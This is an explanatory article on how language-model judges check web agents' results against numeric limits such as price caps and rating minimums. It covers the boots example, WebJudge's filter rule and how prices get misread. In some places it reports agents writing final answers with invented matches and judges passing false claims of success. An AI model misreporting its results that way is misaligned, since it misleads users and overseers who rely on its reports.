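# How language-model judges misread numeric limits when they check a web agent's results

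## What a judge sees and the steps in checking a number

A web agent is a program that carries out a user's task by operating websites. It relies on a language model, a system trained on text and often images, which receives the current page and returns the next action, such as clicking a button, typing text or scrolling down. People use web agents for errands like finding a flight or filling a shopping cart. Many of these errands include a numeric constraint, which requires a quantity to stay above, below or between stated values, called limits. *WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a widely used collection of test tasks on live websites, includes requests for a green Xbox controller rated above 4 stars and for a baked salmon recipe that takes less than 30 minutes and is rated at least 4 stars.

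A trajectory is the record of an agent's attempt at a task. *AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a sequence that alternates between observations, reasoning and actions, and ends with a final observation. An observation can include a screenshot, the page's underlying code structure, and an accessibility tree, which is a text version of the page that lists its elements and labels. A judge is a language model that reads the task and the finished trajectory and decides whether the attempt succeeded.

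An ordinary program could check the results if each task had one known answer, but few tasks on live websites do. Of the 643 tasks in WebVoyager, He and colleagues could give only 22.3% a reference answer that they considered complete and stable in the short term. The others were open-ended, had too many correct answers to list, or depended on information that changes, such as the price of a flight. Programs that look for a particular web address or page element can fail when the site changes. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) re-examined 650 tasks from Mind2Web, an older collection, and found that 47% were no longer valid or had an outdated reference solution. Hand-written rules also miss good results that their writers did not foresee. Across five benchmarks, the official rules passed only 55.9% of the attempts that Lù and colleagues' experts judged successful.

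Human reviewers avoid most of these problems, but they are slow and expensive. *OpenComputer* (2026) reports that a program that can read an application's exact final state agrees with human verdicts more closely than a judge does. An outsider testing an agent on a shop's website normally can't read the shop's records, so a judge checks the results instead.

### Two judges and their inputs

The judge in WebVoyager (He et al.) is GPT-4V, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts images. It works in a single pass. It receives the task, the agent's final written answer and the last *k* screenshots of the attempt, but not the list of actions. It explains its reasoning and ends with "SUCCESS" or "NOT SUCCESS". On 300 tasks, its agreement with human labels rose from 75.3% when it saw only the last screenshot to 85.3% when it saw all of them.

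Later users of this judge have chosen different values of *k*. *FocusMem* (2026) supplies the last five screenshots, and *Scaling Web Agent Training through Automatic Data Generation and Fine-grained Evaluation* (2026) supplies the last fifteen. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) lists a default of the last thirty, or all of them if there are fewer. None of these settings would include a price that appeared only on the fourth screen of a forty-screen attempt.

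The instructions that He and colleagues wrote cover two cases in which the screenshots don't support the agent's answer. If the answer contradicts a screenshot, the judge should trust the screenshot. If the answer contains something that no screenshot shows, the judge should "choose to believe the content". Under the second instruction, the judge can accept a price or a rating with no evidence except the agent's own claim.

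Xue and colleagues designed a second judge, WebJudge, partly in response to these weaknesses. They built it for Online-Mind2Web, their collection of 300 tasks on 136 live websites. It works in three stages:

1. A language model reads the task alone and lists its key points, meaning the conditions that the task explicitly states. Its instructions forbid it to infer or add any others.
2. The model looks at each screenshot separately, describes it, and scores its relevance to the task from 1 to 5. Screenshots that score 3 or more go forward.
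3. The model receives the task, the key points, the selected screenshots with the reasons it gave for them, and the history of the agent's actions. It returns "success" or "failure", under criteria that include a strict rule on how filter ranges must match the request.

Descriptions of WebJudge differ on how many screenshots can reach the third stage. *FocusMem* gives a cap of 50. Rosset and colleagues list five in a comparison table but roughly 30 to 50 in their text. WebJudge scores from two papers may therefore be based on different sets of screenshots.

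WebJudge never reads the agent's final answer. Some agents do not produce one, and Xue and colleagues found that the answers often contain invented material. In one of their examples, the agent Browser Use had to find Nissan and Honda cars for sale near Kentwood, Michigan, but its answer listed cars at dealers in Wisconsin and California as matches. The researchers say such answers are a main reason the WebVoyager judge so often passes failed attempts.

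Both judges receive screenshots but not the accessibility tree, so they can use a number only if it is legible in a screenshot or already stated in text. In the experiments of Xue and colleagues, two of the six agents captured the full length of each page and the others captured only the part visible on screen, so their screenshots could miss a price further down. Lù and colleagues, by contrast, tested a judge that can read the accessibility tree of the final page, and *WebRetriever* (2026) adds the requests that a page sends while the agent works, which help show whether a filter took effect.

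### Counting a judge's mistakes

A judge can pass a failed attempt or fail a successful one, and the usual measures count these errors separately. As a made-up example, suppose people have carefully checked 100 attempts and a judge has ruled on the same 100.

| | Attempt really succeeded | Attempt really failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes it | 34 | 12 | 46 |
| Judge rejects it | 6 | 48 | 54 |
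| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The 12 failed attempts that the judge marked as successes are wrong passes, or false positives. The false positive rate is the share of failed attempts that the judge passes, here 12 of 60, or 20%. The false negative rate is the share of successful attempts that it rejects, here 6 of 40, or 15%. Precision is the share of passed attempts that succeeded, here 34 of 46, or about 74%. The judge and the humans agree on 82 of the 100 attempts.

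Precision depends on the agent as well as the judge. If the two error rates stay the same but a weaker agent succeeds in only 20 of 200 attempts, the judge passes 17 real successes and 36 failures, and precision drops to 32%. A judge that looks adequate on a strong agent can therefore be a poor filter for a weak one. Lù and colleagues use precision as their main measure because researchers often train a model on the attempts that a judge passes. In *Fara-1.5* (2026), for example, attempts on live websites enter the training data only if several language-model checkers accept them.

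Published percentages are not always comparable, because papers divide by different totals. *StructAgent* (2026) compares a WebJudge-style judge with human labels on 150 attempts and reports 7 false positives, or 4.7% of all attempts. If half of the 150 had failed, the false positive rate as defined above, which counts only failed attempts, would be 9.3%. The judges that *OSReward* (2026) examined accept false claims of success far more often than they reject real successes.

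### The boots

An invented shopping task shows where numbers affect a verdict. A user writes, "Add waterproof hiking boots to the cart, size 9 to 10.5, rated at least 4.5, under $100." The agent searches a shop and finds a pair listed "from $94.99" beside a row of four and a half stars. It opens the product page and chooses size 10. In that size the boots cost $104.99. The average rating, printed in small figures, is 4.4, but the shop rounds to the nearest half star when it displays the stars. The agent puts the boots in the cart and stops.

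The size is fine, but the price is $4.99 over the limit and the rating is 0.1 below the minimum. The margin is the distance between the value found and the limit. A near miss is a result that breaks a limit by a small margin, as these boots do twice. The user set both limits explicitly, so the correct verdict is failure.

To reach that verdict for the right reasons, a judge has to get through five steps.

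1. **State the limit.** Turn the request into tests: price < 100, rating ≥ 4.5, and 9 ≤ size ≤ 10.5.
2. **Find the value.** Locate the price of the size actually in the cart, the rating of this product, and the size chosen.
3. **Put it in comparable form.** Bring value and limit to the same unit and precision. Here that means 104.99 dollars, 4.4 stars and size 10. If the shop used European sizes, the judge would have to convert them first.
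4. **Compare.** 104.99 < 100 is false, 4.4 ≥ 4.5 is false, and 9 ≤ 10 ≤ 10.5 is true.
5. **Combine the results into a verdict.** The attempt succeeds only if every requirement holds. Two do not, so it fails.

The existing judges do not keep these steps separate. The WebVoyager judge does all five in one reply. WebJudge has a separate stage for the first step, and its screenshot selection does part of the second. Neither judge has a separate stage for the third or fourth, which happen, if at all, in the text the model writes before its verdict.

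### One mistake at a time

Neither He and colleagues nor Xue and colleagues count misread numbers as a separate kind of judge error. The failures below are inferred from what the two judges receive, and this evidence doesn't show how often each one occurs.

The boots also break two limits, so a judge that misreads the price but reads the rating correctly should still reject them. It would then agree with the human label despite its mistake, so a high agreement rate doesn't prove that a judge handles numbers well. Where a mistake below affects only one limit, the example assumes that the boots satisfy the other.

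The judge can lose the limit at the first step. Suppose WebJudge's list of key points reads "waterproof hiking boots, suitable size, highly rated, affordable". Boots at $104.99 with 4.4 stars fit that description. The last stage includes the original task again, so the model could still recover the figures, but it also has a list that the boots satisfy. A smaller error can affect the rating alone. If "at least 4.5" becomes "4 stars and up", perhaps because the shop's filter offers that option, then 4.4 passes even if every later step is correct.

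The judge can most easily pass a wrong result at the second step, where a single mistake makes both limits appear to be met. It takes its numbers, $94.99 and four and a half stars, from the listing instead of from the product page after the agent chose a size. Both figures appear on the shop's site, but the price is for a different size and the stars only approximate the rating. The judge then correctly calculates that 94.99 is below 100 and 4.5 is at least 4.5.

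The two judges can make this mistake in different ways. The WebVoyager judge might receive final screenshots that show a cart icon with one item but no price, along with an answer that states "$94.99, rated 4.5 stars". Because none of those screenshots mentions a price, the judge's instructions are to believe the answer. WebJudge would ignore that answer, but it might give the listing page a relevance score of 5 and the similar-looking product page a score of 2, so the $104.99 on the product page never reaches the final stage. A misreading at the second stage can also reach the final stage, because the model's written reasons for keeping a screenshot are passed on with the image.

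Filters can mislead a judge in a similar way. If the agent had ticked "under $100", the boots might have stayed in the results because their cheapest size was under $100. One of the annotators who checked attempts for Rosset and colleagues described making a related mistake in a house-cleaning task. The agent had filtered for weekly cleaning, and the annotator at first took the weekly requirement as met. But the provider that the agent finally recommended came from a different source, and nothing confirmed that it cleaned weekly.

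A judge can make an error at the third step even when it has the right page and the right product. Here it reads the star drawing as 4.5 and doesn't use the printed rating of 4.4. The drawing accurately shows a rounded rating, but the rounding adds exactly the 0.1 that the boots need to reach the minimum. Because the boots meet the price requirement, this error alone is enough for the judge to pass them.

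At the fourth step, the judge has already written down a limit of $100 and a price of $104.99, but it writes that the price is within budget. Neither design stops this error from reaching the verdict, because the language model produces the comparison as text and no separate calculation checks it.

The judge can get the last step wrong even after making every comparison correctly. The boots are waterproof, they are hiking boots, the size is right, and they are in the cart. The judge may weigh these four satisfied requirements against two small shortfalls and conclude that the agent has essentially done what the user wanted. That conclusion goes against WebJudge's instructions, under which the agent must meet every requirement, and WebVoyager's, which treat a task with one part missing as unsuccessful. Rosset and colleagues use a more lenient test, whether a reasonable user would consider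 the task done, and they assume that most users forgive trifles such as rounding $5.95 to $6. Rounding a price in a report is different from exceeding a budget, but a judge that has learned to forgive the first may also forgive the second. *Same Executions, Different Gaps* (2026) isolates the effect of the judge's decision rule by changing only that rule and keeping the whole record of each attempt fixed.

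## Turning the user's words into a numeric test

A judge needs an exact limit to compare values against. Most everyday phrases translate directly into an inequality, and the choice of inequality determines whether a value equal to the limit passes.

| The user's words | Test | A value on the limit |
|---|---|---|
| under $100 | price < 100 | $100.00 fails |
| at most $100 | price ≤ 100 | $100.00 passes |
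| above 4 stars | rating > 4 | 4.0 fails |
| at least 4 stars | rating ≥ 4 | 4.0 passes |
| from size 9 to 10.5 | 9 ≤ size ≤ 10.5 | 9 and 10.5 pass |
| before 2015 | year < 2015 | 2015 fails |
| around $100 | 100 − t ≤ price ≤ 100 + t | depends on t |

A limit is strict if a value equal to it fails, and inclusive if that value passes. "Under" sets a strict limit and "at most" an inclusive one. A judge that records "under $100" as "at most $100" changes the answer for only one price, $100.00. Shops often price things just below a round number, so this error will rarely change a verdict about money. It matters more for quantities that vary in larger steps. If a judge records "more than five seats" as "at least five seats", every five-seat car passes. Similarly, if a judge records WebVoyager's request for an Xbox controller rated above 4 stars as "4 stars and up", a controller with an average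 of exactly 4.0 passes.

"Around" is harder, because the user allows some variation without saying how much. In the table, t is the largest acceptable difference. The $104.99 boots are "around $100" if t is $5, but not if t is $2. An agent could ask the user how much variation is acceptable. Rosset and colleagues count an agent as successful if it asks the user for information that the task needs but lacks, and as unsuccessful if it guesses and the result doesn't match what the user meant. A judge works after the attempt has ended, so it can't ask and has to choose t itself, preferably before it sees the price.

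WebJudge's instructions for listing a task's key points cover words such as "cheapest" and "highest-rated", which the model must turn into a sorting requirement, but not "under", "at most" or "around".

When the model writes the test also matters. Rosset and colleagues' judge, the Universal Verifier, scores an attempt against a rubric, a list of separate criteria. In early versions, a single call to the model both wrote the rubric and scored the attempt. With the attempt in view, the model tended to write lenient criteria that the agent could satisfy. The researchers fixed this by having the model write the rubric from the task alone. They don't discuss numeric limits in this context, but limits seem just as vulnerable, since a model that has already been shown a price of $104.99 may be more likely to write "about $100" than "under $100".

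A rubric can also apply the right number to the wrong quantity. Rosset and colleagues let an automated research agent revise their judge's prompts, and the agent added a rule that each criterion must test exactly what the task asks about. Its example was that the number of people who work remotely is not the number of remote job postings. The rule prevented the judge from wrongly passing some results. The same confusion can occur with budgets. If a shopper wants to spend under $100 including delivery, the rubric must test the total, not the item's price.

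### A limit copied wrongly

*Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (Hallak, Ziser and Chechik, 2026) includes a constructed example in which a user wants a car for at least six passengers, priced under $20,000. The model first lists both facts correctly. When it then writes out its firm requirements, it changes six passengers to five and "under $20,000" to "at most $20,000". Although this model is recommending a car rather than judging an attempt, a judge does the same kind of copying when it lists key points or writes a rubric.

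After that mistake, the recommendation can be wrong even if every later step is correct. For example, a five-seat car at $18,000 meets both recorded requirements but has one seat too few for the party.

Hallak and colleagues wrote a small program to catch such errors. It extracts the numbers from the request and from the list of requirements, pairs those that concern the same quantity, and accepts a recorded value if it is within 10% of the requested one. Five differs from six by 16.7%, so the program flags the answer and gives it a score of 0.5, because one of the two quantities matches. Changing the five back to six raises the score to 1.0 and removes the flag. The budget counts as a match in both cases, even though "under" has become "at most", because the program compares only the numbers.

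The 10% allowance leaves a much larger gap than that change of wording does. Suppose the model had recorded the user's $20,000 price cap as $21,900. The program would not flag this, because the $1,900 difference is 9.5% of $20,000. A car at $21,500 would then satisfy the recorded limit while costing $1,500 more than the user's cap.

A percentage tolerance also allows very different errors for different quantities. Ten percent of six seats is 0.6 of a seat, so any wrong whole number would fail. Ten percent of a 4.5-star minimum is 0.45, so a recorded minimum of 4.1 would pass. For model years the rule would be useless, because 10% of 2004 is about 200 years.

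Hallak and colleagues call the tolerance a prototype heuristic and say that compliance must be assessed against the user's exact requirement. Some flexibility in matching is still useful, because a very literal check also makes mistakes. Another of their programs flags a recorded fact if it contains a number absent from the request or shares too few words with the request. Its flags agreed with one assistant's labels in only 44 of 123 clear cases, and the disagreements included different ways of writing the same number. A program can convert both "$20k" and "$20,000" to 20000 and then require the results to be equal, which accepts a different format without accepting a different amount.

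Repeating the user's own words to the model would be a simpler safeguard, but it may not be enough. Hallak and colleagues tested something similar on 400 car requests by filling in the model's list of facts with sentences from the request. With this help, the model recommended a car that people had named in online replies to the same request 22.0% of the time, against 22.9% without it. This is weak evidence about limits, because it measures agreement with other people's suggestions. But in the constructed example, the model had the right facts and dropped one when turning them into requirements, so a check has to look at the requirements themselves.

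We don't know how often models miscopy a budget. Hallak and colleagues audited 3,129 real car recommendations against what users had asked for, but they checked only drivetrain and transmission, not budgets.

### WebJudge's filter rule

WebJudge has an explicit rule for the numeric filters that an agent sets on a website. If a task calls for filtering by a range of money or years, or by a number of beds or bathrooms, Xue and colleagues require the filter to match the request exactly, so the attempt fails if the filter is too narrow or too broad. The version written for Online-Mind2Web includes six examples of failure. The right-hand columns below show how each mistake changes the results.

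| Requested | Filter applied | Effect on the list | Can a listed item break the request? |
|---|---|---|---|
| under $50 | under $25 | hides items from $25 to $49.99 | no |
| $1,500–$2,500 | $2,000–$2,500 | hides items below $2,000 | no |
| before 2015 | 2000–2014 | hides items from before 2000 | no |
| $25–$200 | $0–$200 | adds items below $25 | yes |
| 2004–2012 | 2001–2012 | adds items from 2001 to 2003 | yes |
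| exactly 2 beds | 2 or more beds | adds places with 3 or more beds | yes |

A strict rule makes sense for the many Online-Mind2Web tasks that ask for a list, such as used Audis made before 2015 or infant pajamas below $40. The filtered page is the result in those tasks, so a filter narrower than the user's limit leaves out items the user asked for. Xue and colleagues also fail an agent that types all the requirements into a search box, reasoning that a search cannot guarantee that every result meets them.

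The rule also targets a mistake that agents actually make. Xue and colleagues analyzed the failures of Operator, OpenAI's web agent, and attributed 57.7% of its errors to filtering and sorting. They found that it often overlooked numeric and time limits or applied the wrong range. For instance, when asked for used Mercedes-Benz cars from 2004 to 2012, it set the filter to 2001 to 2012. In another task, it failed to set a time slider correctly for flights arriving between 8 and 11 p.m.

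Yu, Shu and colleagues (2026) use a nearly identical rule in *Ego2Web*, whose judge they adapted from WebJudge. Each of their 500 tasks pairs a first-person video with an errand on a website, such as comparing prices for a toaster shown in the video. Their version of the rule adds ratings to the quantities that must match exactly and keeps five of the six examples, dropping the one about years before 2015. They also tell the model that false positives are worse than false negatives and that it should fail an attempt when in doubt.

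Strict wording doesn't guarantee that a judge will be strict. In experiments by Yu and colleagues, human reviewers found a success rate of 30.6% for an agent running on GPT-5.4. The judge's figure was 23.6% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 38.8% with the smaller Qwen3-VL-Flash. These figures cover whole tasks, including whether the result matched the video, so they don't show how either model applied the numeric rule.

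### The filter and the item

WebJudge's rule works less well when the user wants one item instead of a list. Suppose someone asks for a phone case under $50, and the agent filters for cases under $25 and puts a $19 case in the cart. The user has what they asked for, but the attempt fails under the rule.

A narrow filter can still lead to the wrong item if the user wants the best item in a range. The highest-rated case under $50 might cost $40, and a $25 filter would hide it. The same filter would still show the cheapest case, as long as it left at least one case on the page. So the effect of the mistake depends on the rest of the task, which a test for an exact match between the two ranges doesn't take into account.

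Xue and colleagues recognize part of this problem. In the Online-Mind2Web version, they waive the filter rule if the page already shows every available item and the agent picks one that meets the requirements. Their general-purpose version keeps the filter rule but omits this waiver and the six examples.

Xue and colleagues tested the general-purpose version on attempts that Lù and colleagues' experts had labeled. With OpenAI's o4-mini, it passed only 47.8% of the attempts that the experts judged successful, and Xue and colleagues describe it as overly strict. With GPT-4o, it passed 71.2%. They didn't measure how many rejections came from the filter rule, and the difference between the two models suggests the wording is not the only cause.

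The opposite error leads a judge to pass a result that should fail. A correct filter shows that the agent understood the limit, but it doesn't prove that the item the agent chose complies. In the house-cleaning task described earlier, the weekly filter did not cover the provider that the agent recommended. The annotator later distinguished filtering a platform from verifying a provider.

The same annotator had trouble with a task that asked for the cheapest certified pre-owned Porsche 911 meeting several conditions. The agent correctly filtered for certified cars from 2019 or later within 200 miles and sorted them by price from low to high, so the annotator at first trusted the result. But the filtered list showed a cheaper car than the one the agent chose, so the agent's answer was wrong.

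Rosset and colleagues found more such lapses when they had people judge attempts first on their own and then after reading the Universal Verifier's reasoning. The annotators changed 34 of their verdicts on whether the task was done, about one in six, and 31 of those changes were from success to failure. Some annotators may have deferred to the verifier, but in their comments they described specific evidence they had missed because the search looked methodical. If careful people give too much credit for a correct filter, a language model may well do the same.

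A rubric that attaches the limit to the filter can encourage a judge to overlook the result's actual value. In a hotel task that Rosset and colleagues use to illustrate their improvements, an early rubric required the cheapest hotel with a rating of at least 8.0. The improved version dropped several criteria the user had never requested, but it also replaced the condition on the hotel's rating with an "8/10+" filter. A judge could give full marks for that filter without reading the chosen hotel's score.

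The test should therefore depend on whether the user asked for a list or a single item. For a list, the judge needs to check the filter's range and whether the filter took effect. For a single item, it needs to check that item's own price or rating, and the filter is only supporting evidence. Published error counts can't show how often each kind of mistake occurs, because the error categories that Rosset and colleagues use put wrong settings and results that break a stated requirement under the same code.

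### What a reasonable user would forgive

Even with the right limit and the right item, a judge has to decide how to treat small differences. Rosset and colleagues, for example, allow trivial ones such as rounding $5.95 to $6.

The judge's developers have practical reasons for leniency. Early versions failed many attempts over trivial points, such as an agent's lack of proof for its statement that most courses on Coursera, an online learning site, can be audited for free. Telling the judge to separate nitpicks from critical failures was one of the changes that brought large gains in agreement with human labels. The automated research agent later added a list of things the judge should always treat as nitpicks, including approximate walking times and the symbols that websites use for price levels. This corrected more than ten cases in which the judge had rejected a successful attempt.

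The added leniency doesn't seem to have let more failures through. The researchers automatically discarded any revision that raised the false positive rate on their 140 test attempts, and they kept this one. But the revision combined the nitpick list with other changes, and the researchers don't say how many of the 140 tasks had a result close to a numeric limit. A price symbol such as "$$" may be enough for someone who wants a rough idea of a restaurant's prices, but it can't show whether dinner will cost less than $30.

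Rounding a reported price differs from exceeding a budget because it doesn't change what the user pays. If an agent reports $6 for an item that costs $5.95, the description is off by five cents, but the user still pays $5.95. If an agent puts $104.99 boots in the cart for a user who said "under $100", the description may be accurate, but the purchase costs at least $4.99 more than the user agreed to spend.

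Rounding can cause a wrong verdict when the value is close to the limit. If the budget is "under $6", an item at $5.95 complies, but a judge that rounds the price to $6 will reject it. If the budget is "at most $6", an item at $6.04 is over the limit, but the same judge will accept it. Rounding to the nearest dollar can move a price by up to 50 cents, so it is safe only if the price is more than 50 cents from the limit. A judge can avoid the problem by comparing the exact price with the limit first, and only then allowing for rounding in the agent's report.

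Some users would accept the boots anyway. Rosset and colleagues acknowledge that people differ on which constraints are strict, and give the example of a user who names one restaurant-booking site but may be happy with another. A budget can be flexible too. Hallak and colleagues separate firm requirements from preferences and allow trade-offs only among the preferences. In their car example, the $20,000 cap is firm and lower running costs are a preference. The wording of a request doesn't always show whether a limit is firm, and they allow that such cases may remain unknown.

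The judge can't ask the user, but it can check whether the agent disclosed the difference. In their audit of car recommendations, Hallak and colleagues distinguished violations from trade-offs that the model had disclosed. An agent that reports "the size 10 costs $104.99, which is over your limit" and stops there leaves the decision to the user. If the agent instead adds the boots to the cart without comment, a judge that forgives the extra $4.99 approves a decision that the agent made for the user.

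Small allowances can also add up if several steps each permit one. For the $20,000 car budget, a check with a 10% tolerance could accept a recorded cap of $22,000. If the judge then accepted prices up to 5% over that cap, it would pass a car at $23,100, 15.5% over the user's limit.

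## Finding and reading the right number on the page

A judge can record the limit exactly and compare correctly but still give the wrong verdict because it took the wrong number from the page. A single product page may show a current price, an old price, a saving, a delivery charge and the prices of several other products. Programs that collect prices from websites face the same problem. Kositsyna and Lloret-Gazo (2026), in *Web Price Extraction*, explain that after downloading a page, the program must also work out whether a number is a price, a weight, a rating or a quantity.

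A program by Lloret-Gazo gathers every piece of a page that might contain a price and then discards candidates by rule. For example, it discards a number that the page's code marks as struck through, because that price no longer applies, and a number next to the word "Save", which signals a discount. The program gave perfect results on 577 of 735 websites (78.5%) and made some error on the rest. These results show that finding the price is hard even for a program that does nothing else, but they don't predict how often a language-model judge goes wrong, because a language model can use context that fixed rules miss.

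### When a misreading changes the verdict

Suppose the user wants an item priced under L, the true price is p, and the judge reads the price as r. The judge wrongly passes the item when r < L ≤ p, and wrongly rejects it when p < L ≤ r. If p and r are on the same side of the limit, the verdict is right despite the misreading. For a minimum, such as a rating of at least 4.5, reading the value too high can cause a wrong pass, and reading it too low can cause a wrong rejection.

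The examples in this table are constructed. Each shows one page format and the misreading it invites.

| What the page shows | User's request | Likely misreading | Effect on the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "From $42", but the chosen model costs $58 | under $50 | $42 | wrong pass |
| $129 crossed out, next to $89 | under $100 | $129 | wrong rejection |
| $18.00, with "$1.50 per 100 g" below it | under $10 | $1.50 | wrong pass |
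| $46.00, plus $6.95 for delivery | under $50 including delivery | $46.00 | wrong pass |
| $35 at first, $41 once the buyer selects "large" | under $40 | $35 | wrong pass |
| 1.299 € on a German site | under €1,000 | about €1.30 | wrong pass |
| $19 with a small raised 99, which becomes "$1999" in the page text | under $20 | $1,999 | wrong rejection |
| four and a half stars, drawn for an average of 4.3 | at least 4.5 stars | 4.5 | wrong pass |
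| a men's shoe in UK size 9, roughly a US 10 | US size 9 | US 9 | wrong pass |

Shops have a reason to display their lowest price prominently, and a budget is usually an upper limit, so a judge that takes the most prominent price will tend to pass items that are over budget. A judge that reads a crossed-out price will usually make the opposite error and fail items that are within budget, because the old price is higher. But if the user wanted a gift worth at least $100, reading the crossed-out $129 instead of the current $89 would produce a wrong pass.

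If every price that could apply to the item is under the limit, the judge doesn't need to settle which one is right, because the verdict is the same for all of them. The judge needs to look more closely when the limit falls between two of the possible prices.

### Prices that depend on the buyer's choices

Xia, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLRL*, trained agents in WebShop, a simulated online shop, and used a stronger model to turn past attempts into short written lessons. Their list of common failures includes "Price Shift Oversight", in which the agent selects a size or color and doesn't notice that the price has changed. The suggested remedy is to reread the price after every change of option.

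In one successful example, the agent has to buy men's black work shoes in size 10 for less than $50. The product page shows a range of $35.99 to $45.99, and the price becomes $38.99 once the agent selects black and size 10. A judge could use either end of the range and still reach the right verdict, since both are below $50. If the limit had been $37, a judge using the lower end could have passed the purchase even though the chosen pair was $1.99 over the limit.

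Agents can also buy the wrong version of the right product. *HiPlan* (2025) describes a WebShop agent that had to buy a product with a volume of 6.76 fluid ounces, but skipped the size options and bought the default version. A judge that checked only the product's name would miss this mistake. If the shop listed sizes only in milliliters, the judge would also have to convert 6.76 fluid ounces to 200 milliliters to check the agent's choice.

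*MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* (2025), which compares ways for agents to get information from websites, found that price errors were the main kind of error when agents searched for the cheapest product. Agents also returned the wrong version of a product, such as a special edition instead of the standard one. These agent errors don't show how often a judge looking at the same pages would be misled. Error lists for agents also don't always separate misreading from other mistakes. Rosset and colleagues, for example, give it the same code as miscounting and arithmetic mistakes.

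### Costs outside the main price

Even the correct price for the chosen version may not be the amount that the user's limit applies to. *AgenticShop* (Kim, Heo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that select products to suit a particular shopper's preferences. About 70% of the failures on price came from products over budget. The researchers suggest that this happens because prices vary between versions of a product and between purchase options, and because a budget such as "under $50 including shipping" requires the agent to combine a base price with shipping, taxes and discounts from different places. A language model judged whether each product met the shopper's requirements, so its misreadings could have affected the 70% figure.

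When a budget covers everything, the value to compare is

total = item price + delivery + tax − discounts.

Delivery and tax may appear only at checkout, after the buyer enters an address. In a constructed example, an item costs $48 before an 8% sales tax, and the user wants to pay less than $50 in total. The final cost is $51.84, but an agent that stops at the product page never sees it. The judge then has no evidence for the total and would be wrong to use $48 instead.

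A discount can bring a more expensive bundle within budget when a cheaper one is still over it. One task in *Shopping Companion* (2026) asks for a solar charge controller, a WiFi dongle and a solar inverter on a budget of $405. A voucher takes 30% off if the items come from the same shop and total more than $453. A bundle listed at $430 is too cheap for the voucher and exceeds the budget. A bundle from one shop listed at $500 qualifies and costs $350 after the discount. A judge that compared the listed totals with $405 would reject both bundles, even though the second is within budget.

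With unit prices, the judge must also work out which quantity the user means. In the table, $18.00 is the price of a whole 1.2-kilogram bag and $1.50 is the price of 100 grams, so the judge has to read the label beside each number as well as the number. If the user wants a bag for under $10, the judge should use $18.00 and reject the bag. If the user wants coffee for under $2 per 100 grams, it should use $1.50 and accept the same bag.

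### Punctuation, small type and pictures

A judge can find the right number on the page and still misread its format. In Germany, a comma usually marks the decimal and a period separates thousands, so "1.299 €" means €1,299. A judge that applies the American convention reads it as about €1.30. If it treats the comma as a thousands separator, it reads "12,50 €" as €1,250. The site's language, its currency and the other prices on the page help show which convention applies. If a laptop seems to cost €1.30, the judge has probably misread the punctuation.

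When a price shows its cents in small raised type, the problem a judge faces depends on whether it works from extracted text or a screenshot. A person reads a large 19 followed by a small 99 as $19.99. The page's code, however, may store the two parts separately and distinguish them by size and position instead of a decimal point. A program that extracts the text can then produce "$1999" or "$19 99". The first looks like $1,999. A judge might read the second as $19 and wrongly accept it for a budget of "under $19.50". A model working from a screenshot can see the layout, but it has to make out the small digits.

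A screenshot shows the line through a crossed-out price, but a text version that drops this formatting may contain only "$129 $89", without indicating which price is current. For star ratings, text can be the better source. The image may show four and a half stars while its text label for screen readers gives the average as 4.3. Some labels contain only the rounded figure, though, so the judge still has to check what the number in the label represents.

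Sizes need a label too. A "9" could be a British or an American shoe size, and an American 9 could be men's or women's. The label may appear only in a size chart or at the top of a menu. If the screenshot shows just the selected button, the judge can read the digit correctly and still lack the information to interpret it.

### Screenshots or page text

Lù and colleagues tested how different inputs affect a judge's verdicts. They gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, the record of an agent's actions and reasoning, along with a screenshot of the final page, its accessibility tree, both, or neither. In this table, recall is the share of successful attempts that the judge passed.

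| Final page supplied as | Precision | Recall | Wrong passes for every 100 real successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| screenshot only | 64.5% | 78.3% | 43 |
| accessibility tree only | 61.5% | 86.1% | 54 |
| both | 62.1% | 81.7% | 50 |
| neither | 60.7% | 73.9% | 48 |

The last column gives the number of failures the judge passed for every 100 actual successes, calculated from the other two columns as 100 × recall × (1 / precision − 1). When the researchers added the tree to the screenshot, the judge recognized about three more of every 100 successes but also passed about seven more failures. Lù and colleagues suggest that the extra information distracted the judge.

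Whether the accessibility tree or the screenshot gave higher precision depended on the model. GPT-4o's precision was 69.8% with the tree and 68.1% with the screenshot, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 68.8% with the tree and 69.4% with the screenshot. Recall was higher with the tree for all four models tested both ways.

These 2025 figures cover all the tasks in the collection, including forum posts and work in office software, so they don't show which input is better for reading a price. The judge also received only the final page, so neither the screenshot nor the tree would have helped if the price appeared only on an earlier page. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4o mini, and the differences may not be the same for them.

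Without a screenshot, a judge can miss errors about where an item is on a page. In one case that Lù and colleagues describe, a user asked for the item in the second row and second column. The agent opened the second item in the first row and wrote that it was the right one, and a judge without the screenshot accepted the claim. A similar mistake could happen with prices on a shop's results page, since products and their prices are often arranged in a grid, and a text version may not make clear which price belongs to which product.

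Kim and colleagues compared inputs more recently, although their comparison also covers more than prices. Their system takes screenshots of the whole product page, and a language model uses them and the page's address to extract details such as the brand, price, delivery options and reviews. GPT-5 mini then checks those details against the shopper's requirements. The researchers compared its decisions with human ones on 50 samples using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement after correcting for chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

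| What the judge received | Kappa with human labels |
|---|---|
| extracted product details | 0.73 |
| page address and screenshots, without the extracted details | 0.44 |
| page address only | 0.38 |

Two human reviewers agreed at 0.77, so the judge with extracted details came close to human agreement. This result supports reading the page in a separate step before judging it. But the reviewers examined the extracted details as well as the product page. If they missed a wrong price in those details, they could agree with the judge and both be wrong.

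Better labels seem to help agents too. *Designing Agent-Ready Websites for AI Web Agents* (2026) compared an ordinary shop site with a version that had clearer fields, explicit labels and structured data (information in a fixed format that programs can read). On the ordinary site, agents often found the right product but failed to extract all the information they needed. They made fewer such errors on the clearer version. A judge working with live websites can look for labels and structured data where a shop provides them.

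Screenshots and text have different weaknesses, so a judge could read the number from each source separately and look again if the results differ. For example, if it read $19.99 from the screenshot and $1,999 from the text, the mismatch would reveal the missing decimal point. The GPT-4o mini results suggest that giving one model both inputs at once doesn't guarantee this check.

### When the decisive screenshot is missing

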